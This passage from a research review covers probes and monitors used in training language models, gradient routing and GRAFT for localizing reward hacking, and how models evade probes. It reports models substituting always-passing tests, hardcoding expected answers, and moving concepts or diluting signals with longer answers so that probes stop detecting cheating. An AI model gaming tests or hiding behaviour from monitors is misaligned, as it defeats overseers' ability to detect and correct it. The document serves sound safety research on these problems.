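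Reward models also show that reading activations does not make a judge reliable. They tend to have biases involving an answer's length, position and expressions of uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that these biases correspond roughly to linear directions in the reward model's activations, and that removing the directions reduces the biases. Other faults did not fit a single direction, so a linear method could do only a limited amount about them. A probe used as a reward could have both kinds of fault, and training would exploit them in the same way.

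### Conditions that experiments can test

The conditional view is only as good as its conditions, and experiments could show each of them to be false:

- **Good behaviour wins when it is easy enough to learn.** If so, models should evade a fixed probe more often as researchers make the honest solution harder.
- **Keeping gradients out of the probe makes it harder to fool.** The same probe should hold up better as a reward than as a penalty in the loss.
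- **Networks do not work around an intervention that removes the reason to learn a trait.** The trait should stay rare when training runs much longer, and after the developer removes the intervention.
- **Measures kept out of training remain informative.** They should catch about the same share of the training measure's mistakes after training as before.
- **Some features are expensive to hide.** A model rewarded for hiding such a feature from a detector should get worse at tasks that depend on it.
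- **The damage stays local.** Training a model not to invent facts, for example, should leave deception detectors as accurate as they were.

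## The case for controlling where learning happens

The arguments for banning training on internals, and for allowing it under conditions, mostly concern monitors whose verdicts feed into the loss or the reward. A third group of researchers would keep the verdict out of both and use it only to decide which parameters each example updates. Cheating that fools the monitor then gets no more reward than cheating that the monitor catches, so the reward does not favor fooling the monitor.

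In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to reward hacking. They confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a small set of extra parameters, which they remove after training.

Keeping the verdict out of the reward is not enough. If a developer leaves every reward unchanged but discards the flagged answers, the only cheating that training reinforces is the kind the monitor misses. When Ward and colleagues filtered answers this way with very small models, the models went on cheating almost exclusively in forms that the monitor missed. The model has to keep learning from detected cheating as strongly as before, but what it learns must be stored where the developer can later delete it.

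### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the technique behind this proposal. For each training example, the developer supplies a mask, a set of multipliers for the gradients as they pass back through the network. A multiplier of 1 lets a gradient through, and 0 blocks it. The whole network still takes part in the prediction, but the example updates only the parameters its gradients reach. To remove a skill, the developer adds spare neurons, routes the gradients from examples of that skill to them during training, and deletes the neurons at the end.

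Their test of imperfect supervision used a tiny network that moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The developer wanted it to go to diamonds, but could see which object it had reached in only some episodes, and the network could detect in advance which episodes those were. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a penalty for every observed visit to a ghost, taught the network to avoid ghosts when the developer could see and to seek nearby ones when the developer could not.

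In their test of gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues rewarded the network for reaching either a diamond square or a ghost square. When they could see which square it had reached, they let only the module for that square learn from the episode. They trained both modules normally on all other episodes, and at the end they used the diamond module alone. With 5% of outcomes visible, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as many. The method worked because the diamond module could navigate sensibly by itself, which they warn is not true of such modules in general.

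### Absorption

In most episodes of the grid experiment, the developer had no label, and both modules learned. One might expect ghost-seeking to spread into the diamond module during those episodes. Cloud and colleagues suggest that an effect they call absorption prevents this:

- Routing a few labelled examples to one region creates features there that are useful for a wider range of examples.
- Those features also take part in predictions on related examples without labels, and make the errors on them smaller.
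- Smaller errors produce smaller gradients, so the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

They found signs of this in language models. In one with 303 million parameters, they let the word "California" update only the weights that write to one chosen activation in each of the middle layers. After training, the words most closely associated with that activation also included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, even though they had routed only "California".

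Absorption requires the routed features to be active when the network processes unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with DEMix, an older design in which separate modules handle separate kinds of text. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of forest stories after labelling only some of them. In DEMix, the unlabelled forest stories went through the module for ordinary stories, which learned about forests because the forest module could not help predict the text. With gradient routing, deleting the forest neurons removed more of the knowledge than discarding the labelled stories before training did. It also damaged performance on other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

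### Training with missing labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much unwanted knowledge ends up outside the parameters reserved for it. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish updated only the reserved parameters, while unlabelled text updated all parameters. For some text known to be English, they switched the reserved parameters off, which trained the rest of the model to work without them.

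They then left some of the Spanish text unlabelled and calculated

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) ÷ (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

Discarding the labelled text has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from the Spanish that remains. In one run, 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, lacked labels. After Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.007. In their largest model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the labels missing. Larger models leaked less than smaller ones, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

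To test for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues switched off all the masks in a trained model and measured the gradients from new text. Spanish text produced much stronger updates to the reserved parameters than English text, as expected if absorption was occurring. But the remaining parameters received updates of similar size from both languages. The researchers suspect that the direction of an update matters as well as its size, which would explain why so little Spanish leaked. The measurement supports absorption but does not show that it accounts for the whole effect.

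They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. At any given level of general knowledge, their method left the model knowing less biology than filtering did. The method used up the equivalent of about 5% of the training compute. The removal was also hard to undo. The model needed 350 steps of retraining on biology to recover, compared with 50 for a model whose biology knowledge they had suppressed after training.

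*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters, using a separate removable module for each sensitive subject, such as virology. With every label in place, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. With the labels removed from half of the data, deleting a module worked better than filtering.

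These results are encouraging for a developer who cannot label everything, but in the controlled tests the labels were missing at random. The labelled Spanish stories were typical of all the Spanish stories, so features learned from them fitted the rest. A monitor with a blind spot misses a particular kind of example, which may differ from the kinds it catches in a way the model can learn. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

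### How GRAFT trains a model

Ward and colleagues took up that question for reinforcement learning. Their method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning or GRAFT, works as follows:

1. The developer freezes the original model and adds two equally sized sets of new neurons to every layer, the RETAIN adapter and the FORGET adapter. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the two together add about 0.7%.
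2. With both adapters switched on, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The reward function scores them as usual, and the monitor flags some of them.
3. The training program compares each answer's reward with a baseline, the average reward of the unflagged answers in the same group. Answers above the baseline become more likely and answers below it less likely.
4. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only FORGET, with twice the usual strength.
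5. In the same training steps, the model also practises with RETAIN alone on an "anchor" task, which ideally offers no way to cheat.
6. After training, the developer deletes FORGET and deploys the original model with RETAIN.

The doubling in step 4 keeps the monitor from accidentally influencing the reward. A flagged answer changes only one adapter while an unflagged answer changes two, so without the doubling, training would push about half as hard towards detected cheating as towards undetected cheating, and the model would drift towards the undetected kind. Ward and colleagues also modified their optimizer, because it normally rescales each parameter's updates to a similar size, which would have cancelled the doubling.

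Step 3 uses an unusual baseline to protect RETAIN. Successful cheating tends to get a higher reward than honest work, so if the baseline were an average over the whole group, most unflagged answers would fall below it. On the main task, RETAIN learns only from unflagged answers, so it would mostly learn to avoid them.

The anchor task is needed because only it trains the model in the form the developer will deploy. Without this task, RETAIN could come to depend on FORGET and produce nonsense when FORGET is absent.

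### The banana example

Suppose the model writes four answers to "What color is a banana?" in the question-answering task that rewards filler words. The monitor detects "actually" but misses "indeed".

| Answer | Reward for the fact | Reward for the filler word | Total | Flagged | Total minus baseline | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | No | −0.05 | Both adapters |
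| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | Yes | +0.05 | FORGET, doubled |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | No | +0.05 | Both adapters |
| A banana is actually green. | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | −0.95 | FORGET, doubled |

The rewards and flags come from Ward and colleagues' example. The baseline for this group is the average of the two unflagged totals, 1.05. GRAFT then divides the differences by the spread of the group's rewards, which does not change their order.

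"Actually yellow" and "indeed yellow" are both 0.05 above the baseline, so training does not push the model with both adapters to replace one word with the other. A penalty of 0.2 on flagged answers would have put "indeed yellow" 0.2 above "actually yellow".

RETAIN, by contrast, learns from only two of the four answers, and both push it away from the plain answer and towards the undetected filler word, "indeed". If FORGET had no influence on what RETAIN learns, RETAIN would pick up that word just as a model trained on filtered answers does. GRAFT therefore removes the incentive to switch from detected to undetected cheating, but undetected cheating is still rewarded. Whether the deployed model stays honest depends on how much of that cheating FORGET learns instead of RETAIN.

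### Results on the arithmetic puzzle

The largest reinforcement learning experiment used Qwen3-8B and the arithmetic puzzle in which the model submits both a solution and the test that checks it. The model could cheat by substituting a test that always passes, removing the check against reusing numbers, or changing the numbers to make the puzzle easier. The monitor caught only the substituted tests. After preliminary training that included examples of cheating, but before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of attempts.

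Ward and colleagues trained eight models with GRAFT and three with each alternative, using problems from the programming site LeetCode as the anchor task. Just before FORGET was deleted, the GRAFT models substituted the test in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, cheating of all kinds fell to 1.6%. On a version of the puzzle that allows no cheating, the deployed models solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model, though an appendix gives success rates of 79.2% and 60.2%, a gap of 19 points.

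The comparisons help to show which parts of the method mattered:

- **No intervention.** The models substituted the test in most attempts, and two of the three runs collapsed.
- **A reward penalty.** As described earlier, about 26% of attempts still contained cheating that the monitor missed. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.
- **GRAFT without routing.** Both adapters learned from every answer, and deleting one still left about 22% cheating. The models solved as many puzzles as with GRAFT, so routing accounts for the difference in cheating.
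- **The anchor task alone.** The models did not learn to cheat, but they improved only slightly at the puzzle.
- **Inoculation prompting and preventative steering.** Both encourage the cheating during training and withdraw the encouragement afterwards. They reduced cheating without eliminating it, and the models solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT.

GRAFT's advantage was smaller in a variant where cheating was possible on only half of the prompts. There, models learned the puzzle about equally well under all the methods, and inoculation prompting also matched GRAFT on cheating. Inoculation prompting needs no monitor during training, although Ward and colleagues used the monitor beforehand to find good prompts.

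The experiment does not test how GRAFT handles undetected cheating once a model has started doing it, because the two kinds that the monitor missed never became common. Every successful cheat earns the same full reward, so a model that already substitutes the test gains nothing by removing a check. A penalty takes away the reward for the cheat that the monitor catches, which makes the others worth learning. GRAFT leaves that reward in place, so the detected cheat keeps the others from becoming common. This helps only if the model finds the detected cheat before the undetected ones.

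### Six small tasks with blind spots

Undetected cheating did appear in some of the experiments with SmolLM2-135M, a very small open model. Ward and colleagues built six simple tasks, such as adding numbers, sorting a list and naming the country a city is in. Each task had a flawed reward that gave extra credit for filler words or flattery, for repeating a phrase too often, or for copying a list without sorting it. The monitor missed one form of each cheat, such as a copied list with commas between the numbers. GRAFT produced the least cheating overall of the methods they tested, and models trained with it did better at the tasks than the starting model, although models trained with reward penalties often learned the tasks better.

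In these runs, however, the monitor influenced the reward. Ward and colleagues could not find good anchor tasks for such a weak model, so they used the same task with RETAIN alone and subtracted 2 from the reward of any flagged answer. This applied to a fifth of the answers in each training step. On those answers the deployed form of the model faced ordinary optimization pressure against the monitor, so the results do not fully test the claim that fooling the monitor earns no reward.

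Two other sets of runs suggest that something other than the penalty kept cheating low. In one set, which had no anchor steps, the deployed models still cheated very little, but their performance fell to near zero on two of the six tasks and below the starting model's level on a third. In the other, Ward and colleagues replaced the penalized anchor with prompts on which cheating was impossible, and the deployed models did not cheat at all, even with 16 ordinary answers for every anchor answer. This anchor may account for some or all of their improvement at the tasks, but it could not have taught them to avoid the monitor.

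Which cheating the monitor misses matters more. In the addition task, the monitor caught cheating answers that contained "indeed", which made up about four fifths of the starting model's cheating. When Ward and colleagues reversed this, so that the monitor missed those answers and caught the rest of the cheating, the model trained with GRAFT cheated on about 60% of prompts. The same swap made little difference in two other tasks, where they say the monitor could still detect a substantial share of the cheating.

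The share of cheating that the monitor catches at the start does not reliably predict the outcome. In the household-object task that includes the banana question, the monitor caught only about a fifth of the starting model's cheating, and GRAFT still worked. A developer training a real model would also have trouble calculating this share, because that requires knowing how much cheating the monitor misses.

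Random misses did less harm. Ward and colleagues made the monitor flag only a random 50%, 25% or 10% of the cheating it could detect. GRAFT led to less cheating than a reward penalty at every level, and often reduced it substantially even at 10%. Like the results on missing labels, this suggests that the hard case is a monitor that always misses the same thing.

GRAFT can also fail because it does not change the reward. In one version of the sorting task, the prompts that rewarded copying were hard for the model to distinguish from the others. The model copied the list every time, so there was no sorting to reinforce, and no choice of parameters could have taught it to sort. A penalty did slightly better because it made copying less rewarding.

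### Learning from recorded cheating

Ward and colleagues also tried GRAFT on Qwen3-32B without reinforcement learning. They trained the model to imitate recorded attempts by stronger models at long programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and they labelled a random fifth of those. The labelled recordings updated only the FORGET adapter, and almost all the rest updated both adapters.

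They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to look for ways around the intended solution. The GRAFT model never cheated. The original model and a model trained only on the honest recordings each cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and GRAFT without routing cheated on about 80%. Manual inspection showed that the GRAFT model always attempted an honest solution, and it succeeded about as often as the model trained on honest recordings.

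This is the best evidence that the method can work on larger models and realistic tasks, but it comes from one training run per method. Zero cases in 99 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Without the special prompt, nearly every method kept cheating below about 5%, and GRAFT without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. Ward and colleagues point out that the model's refusal to cheat when told to may be a fault, since a developer could have good reasons for asking. They also chose the labelled recordings at random, so the experiment did not include a blind spot.

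### What keeps undetected cheating out of the deployed model

Ward and colleagues consider three explanations for GRAFT's results. One is that the model may never try undetected cheating because detected cheating already earns reward, as in the arithmetic puzzle. This cannot explain the results with Qwen3-32B, because the recordings contained unlabelled cheating whatever the model did. It also cannot explain the results on the small tasks where undetected cheating continued throughout training.

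FORGET may instead reduce how much the model learns from each undetected cheat, by the same principle as inoculation prompting. The model writes its answers with both adapters on, so if FORGET has made filler words likely in general, "indeed" is already likely. For a single token with probability *p*, the training update to that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. Raising the probability from 1% to 90% cuts this factor from 0.99 to 0.1. In reinforcement learning, a likelier answer also appears more often, which offsets some of the benefit.

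The remaining explanation is absorption, in which FORGET takes a larger share of each update because it already contains the relevant features. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for this weak. In exploratory experiments on the small tasks, they did not find the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues reported. But with Qwen3-32B, GRAFT did better than a method that trains FORGET first and then freezes it. A frozen FORGET can still make cheating less surprising but cannot absorb anything new, so something beyond inoculation probably contributes.

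Inoculation and absorption both require FORGET to learn something broader than the exact cheat that the monitor caught. Ward and colleagues tested this by giving the models from the arithmetic puzzle a set of LeetCode problems with a visible test. With both adapters on, the models cheated on about 40% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. They mostly wrote the test's expected answers into the program, which had not been possible in the puzzle. Deleting FORGET cut the rate to about 10%, so FORGET had learned a tendency that extended to a new kind of cheating. However, in four of five variants with less familiar prompts, the models with both adapters cheated about as often as the starting model, which suggests the tendency was closely tied to the format of the training prompts.

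GRAFT thus removes one source of optimization pressure, but whether it also removes undetected cheating depends on how the model generalizes. If the model learns the cheating that the monitor catches and the cheating that it misses as related behaviors, deleting FORGET can remove both. If it learns them as unrelated, the undetected cheating stays in RETAIN. The developer cannot use the monitor that supplied the flags to tell which has happened.

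### Routing with a monitor that reads activations

GRAFT's reinforcement learning experiments used monitors that read only text. In principle, a probe or another detector that reads activations could supply the flags instead, and it might catch cheating that leaves no trace in the text.

In a small 2026 experiment, an independent researcher tried this with Qwen3-4B on programming problems that the model could pass by overwriting the grader. The researcher took 20 pairs of honest and cheating solutions, averaged the differences in their activations, and used the resulting direction to decide which updates to route. Cheating fell from about 32% to zero, but a direction based on the difference between vampires and werewolves had the same effect.

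The explanation was a flaw in the setup. To save time, the researcher had added cheating solutions from another source to the early training batches, while all the honest solutions came from the model itself, so even an irrelevant direction could separate the two sources. On solutions the model wrote itself, no direction found without labels scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes false alarms more heavily than misses. A direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69. The researcher concluded that such directions were too imprecise for routing.

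False alarms matter because routing an honest answer to FORGET means deleting what the model learned from it. They may be less damaging than the researcher assumed. When Shilov and colleagues introduced random false alarms as well as missed labels, their method still removed more Spanish than filtering in most cases, except when the labels caught all of it. But they did not test a detector whose false alarms fall on one kind of honest work.

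The researcher then dropped the routing and used the activations only to choose starting values for two adapters, tilting one towards cheating and the other towards honest solutions. The trained model cheated at a rate of 0.529. Deleting the adapter tilted towards cheating cut this by 63%, to 0.195, well short of the reduction labelled examples achieved in other experiments. Reversing the tilt left a rate of 0.22, not much worse, so much of the fall may have come from deleting half of the new parameters rather than from the direction itself.

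These results show only that one crude way of reading activations was not precise enough. A well-trained probe might do better, but if it reads the model being trained, it could become less accurate as the activations shift, even though training does not reward the model for evading it.

### Costs, and when to route

A commenter on *Gradient Routing*, Cloud and colleagues' forum post about their work, was unsure whether such techniques could ever impose less than a tenfold overhead. Measured overheads look much lower. Shilov and colleagues measured 5%, and Ward and colleagues report that GRAFT usually needs about as many training steps as ordinary reinforcement learning. Neither result comes from a frontier-size model.

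The team also said in that discussion that it had tried and failed to remove existing knowledge by applying its method after pretraining. GRAFT's task is easier because it targets behaviour that the model picks up during the new training, but its success still depends on design details. Ward and colleagues got weaker separation when they replaced the extra neurons with LoRA adapters, a popular alternative that learns corrections to the model's existing weight matrices. Two corrections to the same matrix receive nearly the same gradient from every unflagged answer, so they tend to learn the same things.

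Ward and colleagues recommend routing only in some cases. A penalty often teaches the task better, and it is the better choice if the monitor has few blind spots or if cheating would otherwise crowd out honest attempts. They advise developers to weigh that benefit against the risk of teaching the model to exploit the monitor. A developer with several monitors can also use some to set the reward and others to choose which parameters to update.

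## Does it matter whether gradients pass through the probe?

One condition proposed for training on internals was that no gradient pass through the probe, which should make the probe harder to fool. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda lists the probe penalty and the probe reward as separate methods and says he does not know how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients. We can answer part of this question mathematically by working out which changes inside the network each method pushes for, but not how far those changes will go in a real training run.

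### Two ways to lower a penalty

Suppose a model cheats in a fraction *p* of its answers, and a probe gives each cheating answer a score *c* and each honest answer zero. The average penalty is *p × c*. If *p* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.9, the penalty is 0.36. Training could cut it to 0.09 by reducing cheating to 10% of answers. It could also leave the cheating alone and shift the activations until the probe gives each cheating answer a score of only 0.225. The product rule separates the two:

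gradient of (p × c) = c × (gradient of p) + p × (gradient of c)

The first part discourages cheating, and the second discourages detection.

The two-part gradient given earlier for a probe's score comes from the same rule. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, *h* for its activations and *R* for a reward that depends on both the text and *h*. The expected reward is the sum, over every possible text, of p(text) × R(text, h), and both factors depend on θ. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, the product rule gives two averages over texts that the model actually produces:

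gradient of E[R] = E[R · ∇ log p(text)] + E[(∂R/∂h)(∂h/∂θ)]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives this for a wide class of models and points out that the first term requires only the value of the reward for each sample, while the second requires its derivative. A probe that returns only "flag" or "no flag" therefore works as a reward but not as a penalty in the loss, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

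A probe penalty on fixed text uses only the second term, and a probe reward uses only the first. To drop the second term, the training program treats the probe's score as a constant. Deep-learning researchers often call this operation "stop gradient" (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019, *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*). If the probe reads a frozen copy, as in Prasad and colleagues' work, the second term is exactly zero because ∂h/∂θ = 0.

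Dropping the gradient term that passes through the probe is different from that term being zero. If the probe reads the model being trained, moving the model's activations would raise the reward, but the training program never computes which way to move them. If the probe reads a frozen copy, moving the trained model's activations would not raise the reward, so the term is zero.

### A toy network that moves a concept

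A very small example shows what the second term can do. A network stores a concept as two numbers, *e1* and *e2*, which start at 1 and 0. Its output is their sum, and its task is to output 1. Since the concept starts entirely in *e1*, a developer's probe reads *e1*. The developer wants to suppress the concept and adds a tenth of the probe's reading to the loss:

loss = (e1 + e2 − 1)² + 0.1 × e1

Training uses gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. At the first step the output is already correct, so only the penalty has a gradient, and *e1* falls to 0.99. That leaves the output slightly too low, so the task pushes both numbers up equally while the penalty keeps pushing *e1* down. The output soon settles at 0.975, where the two pressures balance. From then on, each step moves 0.005 from *e1* to *e2*.

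| Steps | e1 (the probe's reading) | e2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.000 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.938 | 0.038 | 0.975 |
| 100 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.975 |
| 198 | −0.003 | 0.978 | 0.975 |

After about 198 steps the probe reads roughly zero, while the network's output has hardly changed. A retrained probe would detect the concept in *e2* at nearly its original strength. If the developer had fixed *e2* at zero, so that the concept could not move there, training would have stopped with the probe still reading 0.95. Almost all of the fall in the reading therefore comes from the concept moving. Astral Codex Ten described this kind of move for the concept of dishonesty.

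The example makes evasion easier than it would be in practice. The output depends equally on both numbers from the start, so no later layer has to learn to read the concept in a new place, and the task cannot be done without the concept.

The developer could fit a new probe to *e2* and continue training, but the same process would move the concept back to *e1* in about another 200 steps. In this network the concept can only move between those two directions, and each new probe finds it. A real network could also come to represent the concept in a form that no linear probe can read. For this sort of reason, Nanda worries more about refitting a probe regularly during training than about using a fixed one. A commenter objected that a network that has so far moved a concept from one linear direction to another will probably keep doing so, so each new round should carry about the same risk as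 the first. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable". The toy network can't settle this disagreement because it can only represent the concept in forms that a linear probe can read.

### The same network with a probe reward

Suppose instead that the developer uses the probe's reading to lower a reward. The network writes text, and the sum *e1 + e2* determines how likely each text is, so raising *e1* slightly has the same effect on every text's probability as raising *e2* by the same amount. The first term of the gradient is a weighted average of those effects, so each update changes both numbers by the same amount.

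The difference between them therefore stays at 1, however long training lasts and whatever reward the developer chooses. The probe can read zero only if *e2* falls to −1, which would make the sum −1 and change what the network writes. So the reward cannot produce the result that the penalty did, where the probe's reading fell to zero while the sum barely moved.

### Is reinforcement learning only slower?

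A critic of probe rewards argued in 2026 that removing the gradient only slows the optimization. Reinforcement learning is meant for problems with no usable gradient, and it often solves them. If undetected lying earns the highest reward, training should eventually produce it. The delay could even do harm, because weaker optimization pressure also takes longer to remove the lies the probe catches, during which the model may come across lies the probe misses.

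The critic imagined a probe so good that only one answer in 10,000 is an undetected lie. A training run that samples a million answers would still contain about 100 such lies. Reinforcement learning has also taught models to solve problems on the first attempt that the original model would rarely have solved even in 10,000 attempts, so a behaviour that is rare at the start may not stay rare.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty supports this. At the penalty strength of 0.02 used earlier for the filler words, an answer that starts with a probability of one in 10,000 becomes as common as all others combined if its reward is about 0.18 higher than theirs. The formula describes the end of training, not how long it takes to get there. It may take a long time because, according to Schulman and colleagues, estimates of the first term tend to be noisier than estimates of the second,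 and the noise often grows in proportion to the number of things sampled.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives a reason to expect that rewarding answers that pass a probe will favor honesty at first. Suppose an accurate probe flags 16 of a model's first 32 answers. The model did not cheat in almost all of the other 16, so rewarding them mainly reinforces honest work. If the probe instead adds a penalty to the loss, gradient descent can "just wiggle the activations a bit", which is easier than rebuilding the complicated machinery behind reward hacking.

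That argument is sound for the early part of a run. Later, when most of the cheating that the probe flags has gone, what remains is the kind it misses. If that cheating earns more reward than honest work, each update makes it more common, as the critic predicts.

The critic's stronger claim was that a probe reward puts as much pressure on the activations as a penalty does. Someone in the discussion answered with a construction that applies to almost any language model. Each layer reads from a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its own results to it. If you rotate everything the layers write to this list and apply the opposite rotation wherever they read from it, the two rotations cancel, and the new model gives every text exactly the same probability as the old one. (Most models also rescale the list before each layer reads it, but a small adjustment to the weights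 corrects for that.) But every concept now points in a different direction, so the old probe no longer works.

Reinforcement learning does not favor the rotated model. Its updates follow the gradient of log p(text), and the rotation leaves p(text) unchanged for every text, so the updates have no component in the direction of the rotation. In the toy network, this direction raises *e2* and lowers *e1* by the same amount. Common optimizers rescale each parameter's update separately, which can cause some movement in such directions, but that movement is not directed toward a lower probe score.

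The critic's convergence argument also has a gap when the probe reads the model being trained. Convergence results for these methods assume that the updates follow the gradient of the expected reward, but here the updates omit one of that gradient's two terms. Training can therefore stop at a point where shifting the activations would still raise the reward. If the probe reads a frozen copy instead, the results do apply, but the reward then depends only on the text.

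The critic is therefore right that, given enough training, reinforcement learning can find text that fools the probe. But the critic is wrong about hidden activations, because the reward does not favour hiding them while the text stays the same, however long training runs.

### What changes in the text can do

The critic also observed that a model's earlier words affect its activations, which in turn affect its later words. A model might write a long justification before taking a shortcut, and this might change its activations when it takes the shortcut. If that lowers the probe's score, the reward will favour writing the justification. This is a change in the text, so the first term covers it. A frozen copy may not prevent this, because it processes the same justification.

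Longer answers are another possible way to evade a probe. In early experiments for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), simple probes that read either the average of the activations or those of the last token were highly sensitive to answer length, and they became easy to evade as answers grew longer during training. When a probe averages activations, a longer answer can dilute the signs of cheating. If 20 tokens show strong signs, they make up a fifth of a 100-token answer but only a fiftieth of a 1,000-token one.

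The researchers switched to a probe that gives more weight to the most relevant tokens, based on the design Kramár and colleagues developed for Gemini. The episode does not show that the models' answers grew because length lowered the score, since answers often get longer in reinforcement learning for other reasons, but the probe failed regardless of the cause.

Rewards can also shift cheating towards prompts where the probe happens to work badly. Suppose cheating earns 0.5 more reward than honest work before the penalty, and the penalty equals the probe's score. On half of the prompts the probe gives cheating a score of 0.9, and on the other half it gives 0.1. Cheating then earns 0.4 less than honest work on the first half and 0.4 more on the second. If the model starts by cheating 10% of the time on both halves, enough training would make it stop cheating on the first and always cheat on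 the second.

Overall, cheating would rise from 10% to 50%, and the probe's average score on cheating answers would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, even though each cheating answer could have exactly the same activations as before. A developer who compared only the average scores might conclude that the activations had changed.

A commenter on Nanda's post guessed that a probe reward might do more damage than a penalty. The commenter thought backpropagating through a probe would probably break only that probe, while evasion learned from a reward should carry over to other probes. Nanda replied that he would rather do the research. In the toy network, a retrained probe easily found the concept, which fits the first claim. The second is plausible when several probes fail on the same kind of text, though someone reading the text might still notice the evasion.

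### Drift without any reward for evasion

Activations can also change as a side effect of learning something else, which can make a probe less accurate without any pressure to evade it. In the toy network under reinforcement learning, the task might come to reward texts that need a sum of 3, with no probe in the reward. Each update changes both numbers equally, so they go from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The probe used to read the whole concept and now reads two thirds of it.

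A frozen copy keeps this drift out of the reward, but the finished model's activations have still drifted, so it does not help a developer who wants to run the same probe on that model. A comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks a frozen copy above a probe reward and puts gradients through the probe last. The derivation supports this order for changes to the activations, but it shows no advantage to a frozen copy for changes to the text.

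The developer can also bring back the missing pressure by accident. If a company trains several models and keeps the one with the best probe scores, it compares different activations behind similar text, which reinforcement learning within a single run never does. A commenter on the same post gave a formula for a company that trains new models until one passes its checks. If 60% of its models are aligned and pass, 30% are misaligned and fail, and 10% are misaligned and pass, the model it keeps is misaligned with probability 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 14%. Selection has raised the share of models that are misaligned but pass from 10% to about 14%, even though no gradient passed through the checks.

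### A test on toxic replies

Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B both with and without a gradient through the probe. For the version without one, they used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The reply that the probe scored as least toxic became the preferred answer, and the one it scored as most toxic became the rejected answer. In a comparison run, a text classifier chose the pairs instead.

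The probe did all its scoring on the original model before training started, so it effectively read a frozen copy. The training loss contained only the probabilities of fixed texts, with no term for the activations.

For the version with a gradient, they fine-tuned the model to predict toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss. This resembles the toy network, since the model had to keep predicting toxic text while producing activations that the probe scored as harmless. They then measured toxicity on 100 new prompts and tested the probes used in training, probes held out of training, and new probes fitted to the trained model. The original model gave toxic replies to 22% or 23% of prompts.

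| Training method | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
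| Fine-tuning, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Preference training with a probe reduced toxicity by more than a third and left the probe accurate. If the training had mainly taught the model to be toxic in ways the probe misses, the training probe's AUC should have fallen well below 0.977. Training on a text classifier's judgements led to slightly fewer toxic replies than training with the probe, but the same classifier also measured toxicity in the final test, which may have favoured the model trained on it.

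The run that used no probe had the lowest AUCs. Nothing in that run rewarded evasion, so the low AUCs probably reflect drift. A retrained probe would have adapted to a rotation, but it reached only 0.770, so rotation alone does not explain the result. The remaining toxic replies may also have been milder and harder to classify.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training with a probe keeps toxicity detectable because the model has to distinguish between answers that the probe scored differently. This is possible, but the loss does not require the model to make that distinction in a form the probe can detect. Any such benefit would be a side effect of how the model learns and could disappear in another setting.

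The fine-tuning results show the same pattern as the toy network, but more weakly. With one probe in the loss, that probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without a penalty. A retrained probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the probe's scores generally but mostly preserved their order. If so, AUC would understate the damage to a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold, and the developer would have to lower the threshold to catch the same replies.

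The penalty itself prevented only three toxic replies in 100. In a separate set of runs, raising its strength from 1 to 1,000 never brought toxicity below 32%. This may be partly because the researchers fitted the probe to averages over single replies but applied the penalty to an average over every token in a training batch.

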